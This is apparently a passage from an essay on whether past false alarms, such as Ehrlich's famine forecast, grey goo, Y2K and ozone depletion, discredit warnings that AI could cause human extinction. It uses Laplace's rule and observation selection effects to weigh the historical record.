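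Severe distress is just as hard to trace to warnings. A person with an anxiety disorder may fasten on AI because it is in the news, and might have fastened on a disease or a war in another year. In that case the warning affected what the person feared, but did not cause the illness. For someone else, a confident prediction that everyone will die by 2030 could turn ordinary worry into despair. The weak correlation between stress and expecting extinction counts against a large effect on most people, but it could miss a severe effect on the few who are most vulnerable, because harm to one person in a thousand would barely change an average.

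### One reading and years of warnings

Nearly all the AI studies measured opinions within about an hour of a single reading. Even a well-documented immediate change could fade by the end of the week, or it could grow if a reader who had never thought about AI began to notice later stories about it.

Years of warnings could affect people in ways that one warning can't. People may get used to them. They may come to feel helpless after hearing repeatedly about a danger that nobody seems to be dealing with, which is closer to what Pinker fears than anything these experiments tested. Or they may join a group, where other people give them something to do. The experiments can't distinguish these possibilities because they were too short for any of them to happen.

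The comparison groups are also a problem, because experimenters cannot control what participants have heard since 2023. Hou's readers had probably already met the idea of AI killing everyone, in the news or at the cinema, so the experiment measured the effect of one more warning. If the first few warnings changed people most, later experiments would find small effects even if the warnings as a whole had changed people a great deal. Coxon's thread made this problem worse because it left fewer people who had never heard such a warning.

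Participants in laboratory studies read what researchers assign and are paid to finish it. At home, people who find a subject unbearable can skip it, while those who are already anxious may read about it for hours. A warning's average effect on people who had to read it could therefore be quite different from its effect on people who seek it out.

Repeated surveys cover a longer period. Since December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on the subject, has asked members of the public to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century. It counts how many mention AI or something similar without prompting. This is a sensible way to track awareness, but it doesn't show whether a person who names AI is campaigning, despairing, or carrying on as usual.

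A better study would follow the same few thousand people for a year or two. Researchers could randomly assign each person a weekly newsletter that includes extinction warnings, the same newsletter with practical steps added, or a newsletter about another subject. They would record sleep, mood, donations, votes and letters to politicians, and keep asking about these after the newsletters stopped. They would also have to decide beforehand how much distress would require them to stop the study early.

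## What past false alarms prove

People who have heard years of warnings may ignore the next one because the earlier disasters never came. James Lewis makes the plainest version of this argument in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He treats the fear of AI as the latest in a long line of panics and says that every earlier one was mistaken. In 1964 a magazine announced an age of famine, but obesity became widespread instead. In the early 1970s writers thought the planet couldn't sustain 4 billion people, but it now has 8 billion. Lewis doesn't discuss how AI might be dangerous, because he thinks the record of false alarms has already settled the question.

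Lewis's list of false alarms is weaker than it looks. It includes the zombie apocalypse, which nobody seriously forecast. It also includes a pundit's 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people. Lewis answers that Covid-19 killed 7 million, but that figure counts only the deaths that governments reported. The World Health Organization estimated that almost 15 million more people than usual died in 2020 and 2021 alone. The pundit somewhat overstated the toll, but a deadly pandemic did begin soon afterward, so the prediction is a poor example of a false alarm.

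Lewis also makes an exception for nuclear war, which he accepts as a real existential danger although it hasn't happened either. He knows what thousands of warheads would do, so in this one case he judges the danger by how it would work.

*The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a 2026 Palladium essay by Ben Landau-Taylor, traces predictions of catastrophe from the years after the First World War, when politicians and writers across Europe expected new weapons to end civilisation, through fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, pollution and global warming to AI. He finds the same pattern each time. Thinkers describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Popularisers drop the caveats and predict disaster within a decade or two. The public loses interest after twenty or thirty years, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument. But he also says that each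 prediction needs judging on its own merits, and that technology's power to destroy has grown since 1918.

Wakefield (2026), a geographer, made a related argument in the same magazine that July. *Frontier Panic* holds that AI has taken the place climate change had in the 2010s, with the same talk of thresholds and the same experts guarding them. That might explain why people are ready to be afraid, but it is poor evidence that the fear is mistaken, since the planet did get warmer.

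### The famines that didn't come

In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich declared in *The Population Bomb* that the battle to feed humanity was over. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s regardless of any emergency programmes. The decade's famines, including one in Bangladesh in 1974, killed a few million people in total.

Ehrlich's defenders can't say that his warning prevented the disaster. Norman Borlaug and others had been breeding high-yielding wheat since the 1940s, and India and Pakistan were already planting it when Ehrlich's book came out. India's wheat harvest roughly doubled within a few years. Officials who feared famine did speed up the planting, but they had begun before the book appeared. The defence also contradicts Ehrlich's own claim that no programme could work.

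The mistake could have done great harm, because Ehrlich supported a proposal to stop sending food to countries that seemed beyond saving, including India. In 1976 and 1977 the Indian government sterilised some 8 million people, many of them under pressure. It would be unfair to blame Ehrlich for the policy, since Western donors had worried about India's population long before the book. But the sterilisations are the kind of harm Pinker has in mind when he says alarm makes governments reckless.

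Lewis recommends a book about the bet Ehrlich made in 1980 with the economist Julian Simon, who said that five metals would be cheaper in ten years. Ehrlich lost and sent a cheque for $576.07. The bet proves less than the famine forecast does, because economists who later tried the same bet on every ten-year period since 1900 found that Ehrlich would have won more often than not. The famine forecast gave a number and a deadline, and the number was wrong by a factor of perhaps a hundred.

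### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", machines too small to see that build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If each machine copied itself every 1,000 seconds, one machine would become 2^36, or about 68 billion, in ten hours. Drexler warned that if such machines escaped and could feed on ordinary matter, they might turn the living world into more of themselves, a result people called grey goo.

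Bill Joy, a founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought warnings about self-replicating technology to a wide audience in April 2000 with an essay in *Wired*, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He feared nanotechnology, genetic engineering and robotics because their products might reproduce, whereas a nuclear bomb explodes only once. Building a nuclear bomb also takes rare materials and a large factory, but Joy thought small groups might soon need only knowledge to do comparable damage. He asked scientists to give up some lines of research.

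John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid replied that Joy had predicted where the technology would go without considering how society would respond. They gave the example of genetically modified food, which had also looked unstoppable until shoppers and protesters turned against it. This is a good criticism of many alarms, because people usually respond as a danger grows. But it is a weak reason to ignore alarms, since the protesters who slowed modified crops were themselves raising one.

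The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, objected that the assemblers were impossible. He argued that their fingers would be made of atoms and so would be too fat to fit where they had to work, and that the atoms they picked up would stick to them. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers and that living cells already build proteins with molecular machinery. *Chemical & Engineering News* published their exchange in 2003. Near the end, Smalley told Drexler that he and the people around him "have scared our children". Whether they had scared children is a separate question from whether the assemblers were possible.

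Nobody banned nanotechnology research, and nobody had to act to prevent a disaster. Governments funded a great deal of the research, which produced coatings and fine particles. In 2004 Drexler, who had raised the alarm, largely withdrew it in a co-written paper, which argued that molecular factories wouldn't need to reproduce and that a runaway replicator was unlikely to arise by accident, though somebody might build one on purpose.

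Grey goo is still a slightly odd example of a failed prediction, because the warning was about what an assembler could do, and nobody has built one. Critics can fairly say that Joy drew attention to a machine that wasn't coming. He also feared intelligent robots, but he expected computers to match the power of a human brain about thirty years after his essay, and that period had not ended by 2026.

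### The Y2K bug

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved expensive storage by writing years with two digits. When 1999 ended, a computer that read "00" as 1900 might reject a valid card, miscalculate a pension or stop. Almost every large organisation had such programs, and they would all reach 2000 at the same time.

Predictions about Y2K varied widely. Survivalists expected the end of the world as we know it. Robert Bennett, who chaired the US Senate's committee on the problem, said in June 1998 that he didn't know whether to expect a "bump in the road" or a worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*. By March 1999, his committee thought talk of the death of civilisation was greatly exaggerated, as Baptist Press' *Y2K ‘very real,’ more effort needed to avert disruptions* reported. That December, the international centre coordinating the repairs forecast many errors with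 only a moderate impact, according to Government Executive (1999). By the end, the official forecasts were much milder than Pinker's account of falling planes and melting reactors.

Pinker also gives the cost as $100 billion worldwide. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, attributes that figure to the Commerce Department, which estimated it for the United States alone. Worldwide estimates ran as high as $500 billion.

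Very little happened at midnight on January 1, 2000. About 800 slot machines shut down in Delaware, and a video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 for a film listed as a century overdue. A faulty repair cut off the Pentagon's satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

#### Repellent and elephants

Pinker compares the programmers who took credit for this with a man selling elephant repellent, who points out that there are no elephants around. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”* quotes the programmers' side of it from the forecaster Paul Saffo: "you never get credit for the disasters you avert". This is the prevention paradox. If a warning leads people to prevent a disaster, it looks afterwards just like a false alarm. (Epidemiologists use the same name for a different idea.)

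When a well-prepared country avoids a predicted disaster, that can't show whether the warning was right, because both the people who believed it and the people who doubted it expected that outcome. What happened to those who didn't prepare is better evidence, because they should have suffered only if the danger was real.

*What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) quotes a 1999 report about a software failure at an aluminium plant. On 31 December 1996, the 366th day of a leap year, the plant's control system subtracted 366 from 366, couldn't handle the resulting zero, and shut everything down, damaging equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its operators heard about the failure in time and switched to manual control, which saved millions of dollars. Without the damage at the first plant as evidence, a sceptic could have told the Tasmanian operators that they had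 worried about nothing.

Italy is supposed to show what happened to a country that did not prepare for Y2K. Quiggin (2005), who had predicted in 1999 that little would go wrong, makes the best case for this in *The Y2K scare*. Italy's official Y2K body first met only in February 1999, and its head thought that just 20 percent of Italians considered the bug a serious problem. A British task force advised travellers to stay out of Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Italy had no serious trouble, and neither did the many small firms and schools elsewhere that had done nothing.

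Officials suggested that such countries depended less on computers. Quiggin calls this absurd for Italy, and adds that a country with older machines should have had more trouble with two-digit dates. He concludes that most organisations should have repaired systems as they broke, except for the few that could never be allowed to stop.

#### How unprepared they were

The first weakness of the comparison is that Italy did prepare. Thomas, who led Y2K work at the consultancy Deloitte, cites an estimate that Italy spent $2.5 billion in 1999, against $34 billion in the United States. That was $97 per telephone line in Italy and $195 in the United States, with telephone lines serving as a rough measure of how many computers a country had. By that measure, Italy still spent a good deal, about half as much as the United States. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) similarly reports that Italy's government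 was less active in public but its large corporations "certainly didn't ignore Y2K".

Late starters also benefited from other people's work. International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) reports that repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996 and later fell to a few cents as automatic tools improved. Suppliers who corrected a product for American customers had also corrected it for Italian ones. Quiggin replies that Australia should then have waited, as Italy did. That would have been sensible for Australia, but if every country had waited, nobody would have made the tools.

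The unprepared also had somewhat more trouble than Quiggin and Pinker suggest. The Senate committee lists failures in the courts of Naples and Venice, a court system in Bari that erased its data for 1999, and malfunctions at more than 15 percent of France's small businesses. It couldn't verify each report, but it also noticed that 32 countries had officially reported no incidents when reliable news services had found some. Bennett said that many people abroad "were simply embarrassed about their Y2K problems", according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

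The saddest failure was in Britain, where a hospital in Sheffield had not protected the software that calculated the risk of Down's syndrome in pregnancy from the millennium bug. About 150 women got wrong results, and the error went unnoticed for four months. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reports that four of the women gave birth to children with the syndrome after the hospital had told them their risk was low. Waiting for software to fail before repairing it is a poor policy when nobody can tell that it has failed.

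#### Faults that people found in time

Tests before 2000 provide the most direct evidence that some of the danger was real. Britain's Ministry of Defence found a fault that would have stopped its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing. When a Swedish utility set a nuclear reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, the computers shut the reactor down. When Chrysler set the clocks at a car plant to the same date in 1997, the security system wouldn't let anyone in or out. This evidence doesn't depend on comparing countries, because engineers observed the faults directly.

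They don't show that civilisation was in danger either. The frightening scenarios depended mostly on chips embedded in lifts, pumps and power stations. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 percent of these to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, according to the Senate committee, tests pointed to 0.001 percent, so the earlier estimate was at least 2,000 times too high. Kraft found a higher but still low rate in its factories, with date problems in about three of the 832 industrial controllers it tested.

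The Y2K bug was a real problem with an exaggerated worst case. Much of the repair work on payrolls, banks and billing probably paid for itself, unlike much of the checking of fax machines and microwave ovens. The television documentary that Pinker cites reported that the United States might have overspent by 30 percent, but also that the work helped financial markets reopen quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Governments hardly attempted a thorough evaluation (Australia's account of its programme was 17 pages long), so neither claim is based on one.

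Quiggin's explanation for the overspending is more useful than his total. A manager who chose to wait and see would save the company some money if he was right, but would lose his job or a lawsuit if he was wrong. Checking everything avoided that risk, because he could always credit the repairs if nothing went wrong. Quiggin notes that the panic was strongest in English-speaking countries, where people sue more readily. Twenty-five years later, he wrote that hardly anyone had changed their mind. In *Y2K*, he also concedes that the repairs worked for large organisations whose essential systems relied on correct dates.

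When a danger is small, AI researchers can make a comparison like the one between the two aluminium plants by running the same model with and without a safeguard and counting the break-ins. They can't do this for extinction, because there is no second planet where people ignored the warning.

### An alarm that governments heeded

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators. They calculated that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. A chlorine atom can destroy one ozone molecule after another, so a small amount does a lot of damage. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer.

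Manufacturers disputed this for years. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over one part of Antarctica had fallen by about a third. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later and have since phased out nearly all the gases it covers. UN scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

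Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, and the atmosphere mixes everyone's gases, so there is no unprotected atmosphere to compare with ours. Scientists instead use a model to estimate what would have happened. NASA researchers calculated in 2009 that, without controls, about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been destroyed by 2065. There is reason to trust this estimate because aircraft had measured ozone falling where reactive chlorine rose.

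A history of alarms that came to nothing can include alarms that were heeded. Landau-Taylor's history lists CFCs among the pollution problems that "the normal operation of industry" was able to solve, but a few lines later he says that most wealthy countries "mandated" the improvements. Companies invented the substitutes because governments made them do it, and governments acted because of warnings.

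The main error of the chemists who warned about ozone loss was to understate the danger, as nobody had predicted a hole over Antarctica. The case shows that specialists can be right about an invisible danger from a popular product while the people who sell it say otherwise. But it offers only limited support to people who warn of extinction, since Bostrom used a thinning ozone layer as his example of a global harm that humanity could endure.

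### What twenty false alarms are worth

Suppose that 20 past warnings of technological catastrophe were all false. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a rule for estimating the chance that the next one is true. If *s* out of *n* past warnings came true, the estimate is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). With none true out of 20, that is 1/22, or about 4.5 percent.

The rule assumes that, before seeing any alarms, a person thinks every possible rate of true alarms equally likely. Call the rate *r*. The chance of 20 false alarms in a row is then (1 − *r*)^20, so low rates fit the record much better than high ones. Weighting each rate by how well it fits and taking the average gives

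∫ *r*(1 − *r*)^20 d*r* ÷ ∫ (1 − *r*)^20 d*r* = (1/462) ÷ (1/21) = 1/22,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

By Price's rule, a 4.5 percent chance of catastrophe would justify a great deal of attention. To lower the estimate to 1 in 1,000, a sceptic would need 998 false alarms and no true one.

Sceptics can fairly object that the rule is far too generous to people who raise alarms, because it gives the very first alarm a 50 percent chance of being true. If a person instead starts at 1 percent, and holds that estimate as firmly as if she had already seen 98 false alarms, then 20 actual false alarms lower it only to 1/120, or about 0.8 percent. She is still a sceptic, but mainly because of her starting estimate, which the record has hardly changed.

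Past false alarms discredit confident warnings much more than cautious ones. If 20 people each correctly gave a separate disaster a 10 percent chance, there would still be a 12 percent chance that none of the disasters happened (0.9^20). At 4 percent each, that chance would be 44 percent, and at 90 percent each, it would be practically zero. Ehrlich said that hundreds of millions would starve, so one decade was enough to refute him, but no number of years without a catastrophe would show that Coxon was wrong to say that AI "could" kill everyone.

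### Which alarms to count

These calculations take the list of 20 as given, but someone had to decide what went on it. The estimate changes a good deal with the choice:

| Alarms counted | True / total | Laplace's estimate for the next |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty false alarms | 0 / 20 | 4.5% |
| The same twenty, plus ozone | 1 / 21 | 8.7% |
| Famine, grey goo, Y2K and ozone, with Y2K as false | 1 / 4 | 33% |
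| The same four, with Y2K as true | 2 / 4 | 50% |

The last two figures are unreliable because they come from four cases chosen for being instructive, but Lewis chose his cases too. True alarms are easy to leave out because people stop thinking of them as alarms. Few people who list technological panics think of asbestos or leaded petrol, where those who worried were right.

It is often unclear whether an alarm was false. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly from the air. Civilisation survived, so Landau-Taylor counts the warning as a failure, but by his own figures the war killed about 7 percent of Europe's people. Although Baldwin was wrong about the end of civilisation, he correctly predicted that a catastrophe was coming and that aircraft would burn cities.

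It might be better to compare only warnings from people who know the technology, but the examples are mixed. Molina and Rowland were chemists writing about chemistry, while Ehrlich studied butterflies and wrote about farming. That would favour Coxon and Hubinger, who worked on the systems they fear. But Drexler knew more about assemblers than almost anyone, and many of the people who oversold Y2K were computer consultants. People can too easily choose which warnings to compare after deciding what the answer should be. A fairer test would set the rules first. For example, it could take every warning that included a predicted date and death toll from a few scientific journals between 1950 and 2000, and have people who don't know the test's purpose judge what happened.

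Even then, using Laplace's rule would mean assuming that every alarm has the same chance of coming true. Landau-Taylor concedes that technology keeps becoming more destructive, which is a reason to doubt that assumption. A long run of safe years with gunpowder, for example, is weak evidence about the risk from hydrogen bombs.

### A record that only survivors can keep

No list of past alarms could include a warning of human extinction that came true, because nobody would be left to write the list. Torres quotes the astronomer Milan Ćirković on this observation selection effect. Ćirković calls it a fallacy to say that existential disasters needn't worry us because none has happened in a thousand or a million years.

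If 1,000 planets like Earth each faced 20 dangers in turn, with a 10 percent chance of extinction every time, about 122 would survive. Historians on the surviving planets would find 20 warnings and no extinctions, just as they would on a planet where every danger was imaginary. They would be badly wrong to conclude from this record that warnings of extinction are silly.

People may still be able to learn from their survival, even if they could not have observed the alternative. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a man who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen. He could not have observed his own death, but he can reasonably suspect that they meant to miss. Suppose a historian looks back on twenty supposed dangers and starts out thinking it equally likely that all were imaginary and that each carried a 10 percent risk. If she can treat survival as ordinary evidence, her probability that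 the dangers were real falls from 50 percent to about 11 percent. If she can't, because she was bound to find herself among the survivors, it stays at 50 percent. Philosophers still disagree about which is right.

People who warn about AI sometimes apply the selection effect too broadly. It hides only disasters that leave no one to describe them. The famines Ehrlich predicted and a computer failure on New Year's Day 2000 would both have left billions of witnesses, so the selection effect can't explain why we have no record of them. Their absence is good evidence that those forecasts were wrong.

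For natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, the long record is reassuring. Our species has lasted some 300,000 years. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall calculated that we would be very unlikely to have survived this long if the annual chance of extinction from natural causes were above 1 in 14,000. They also checked whether their estimate was biased because only a species that has survived can make one, and found little reason to think so. A similar calculation for nuclear weapons has only about 80 years of data, and there is no data for AI that is more capable than people.
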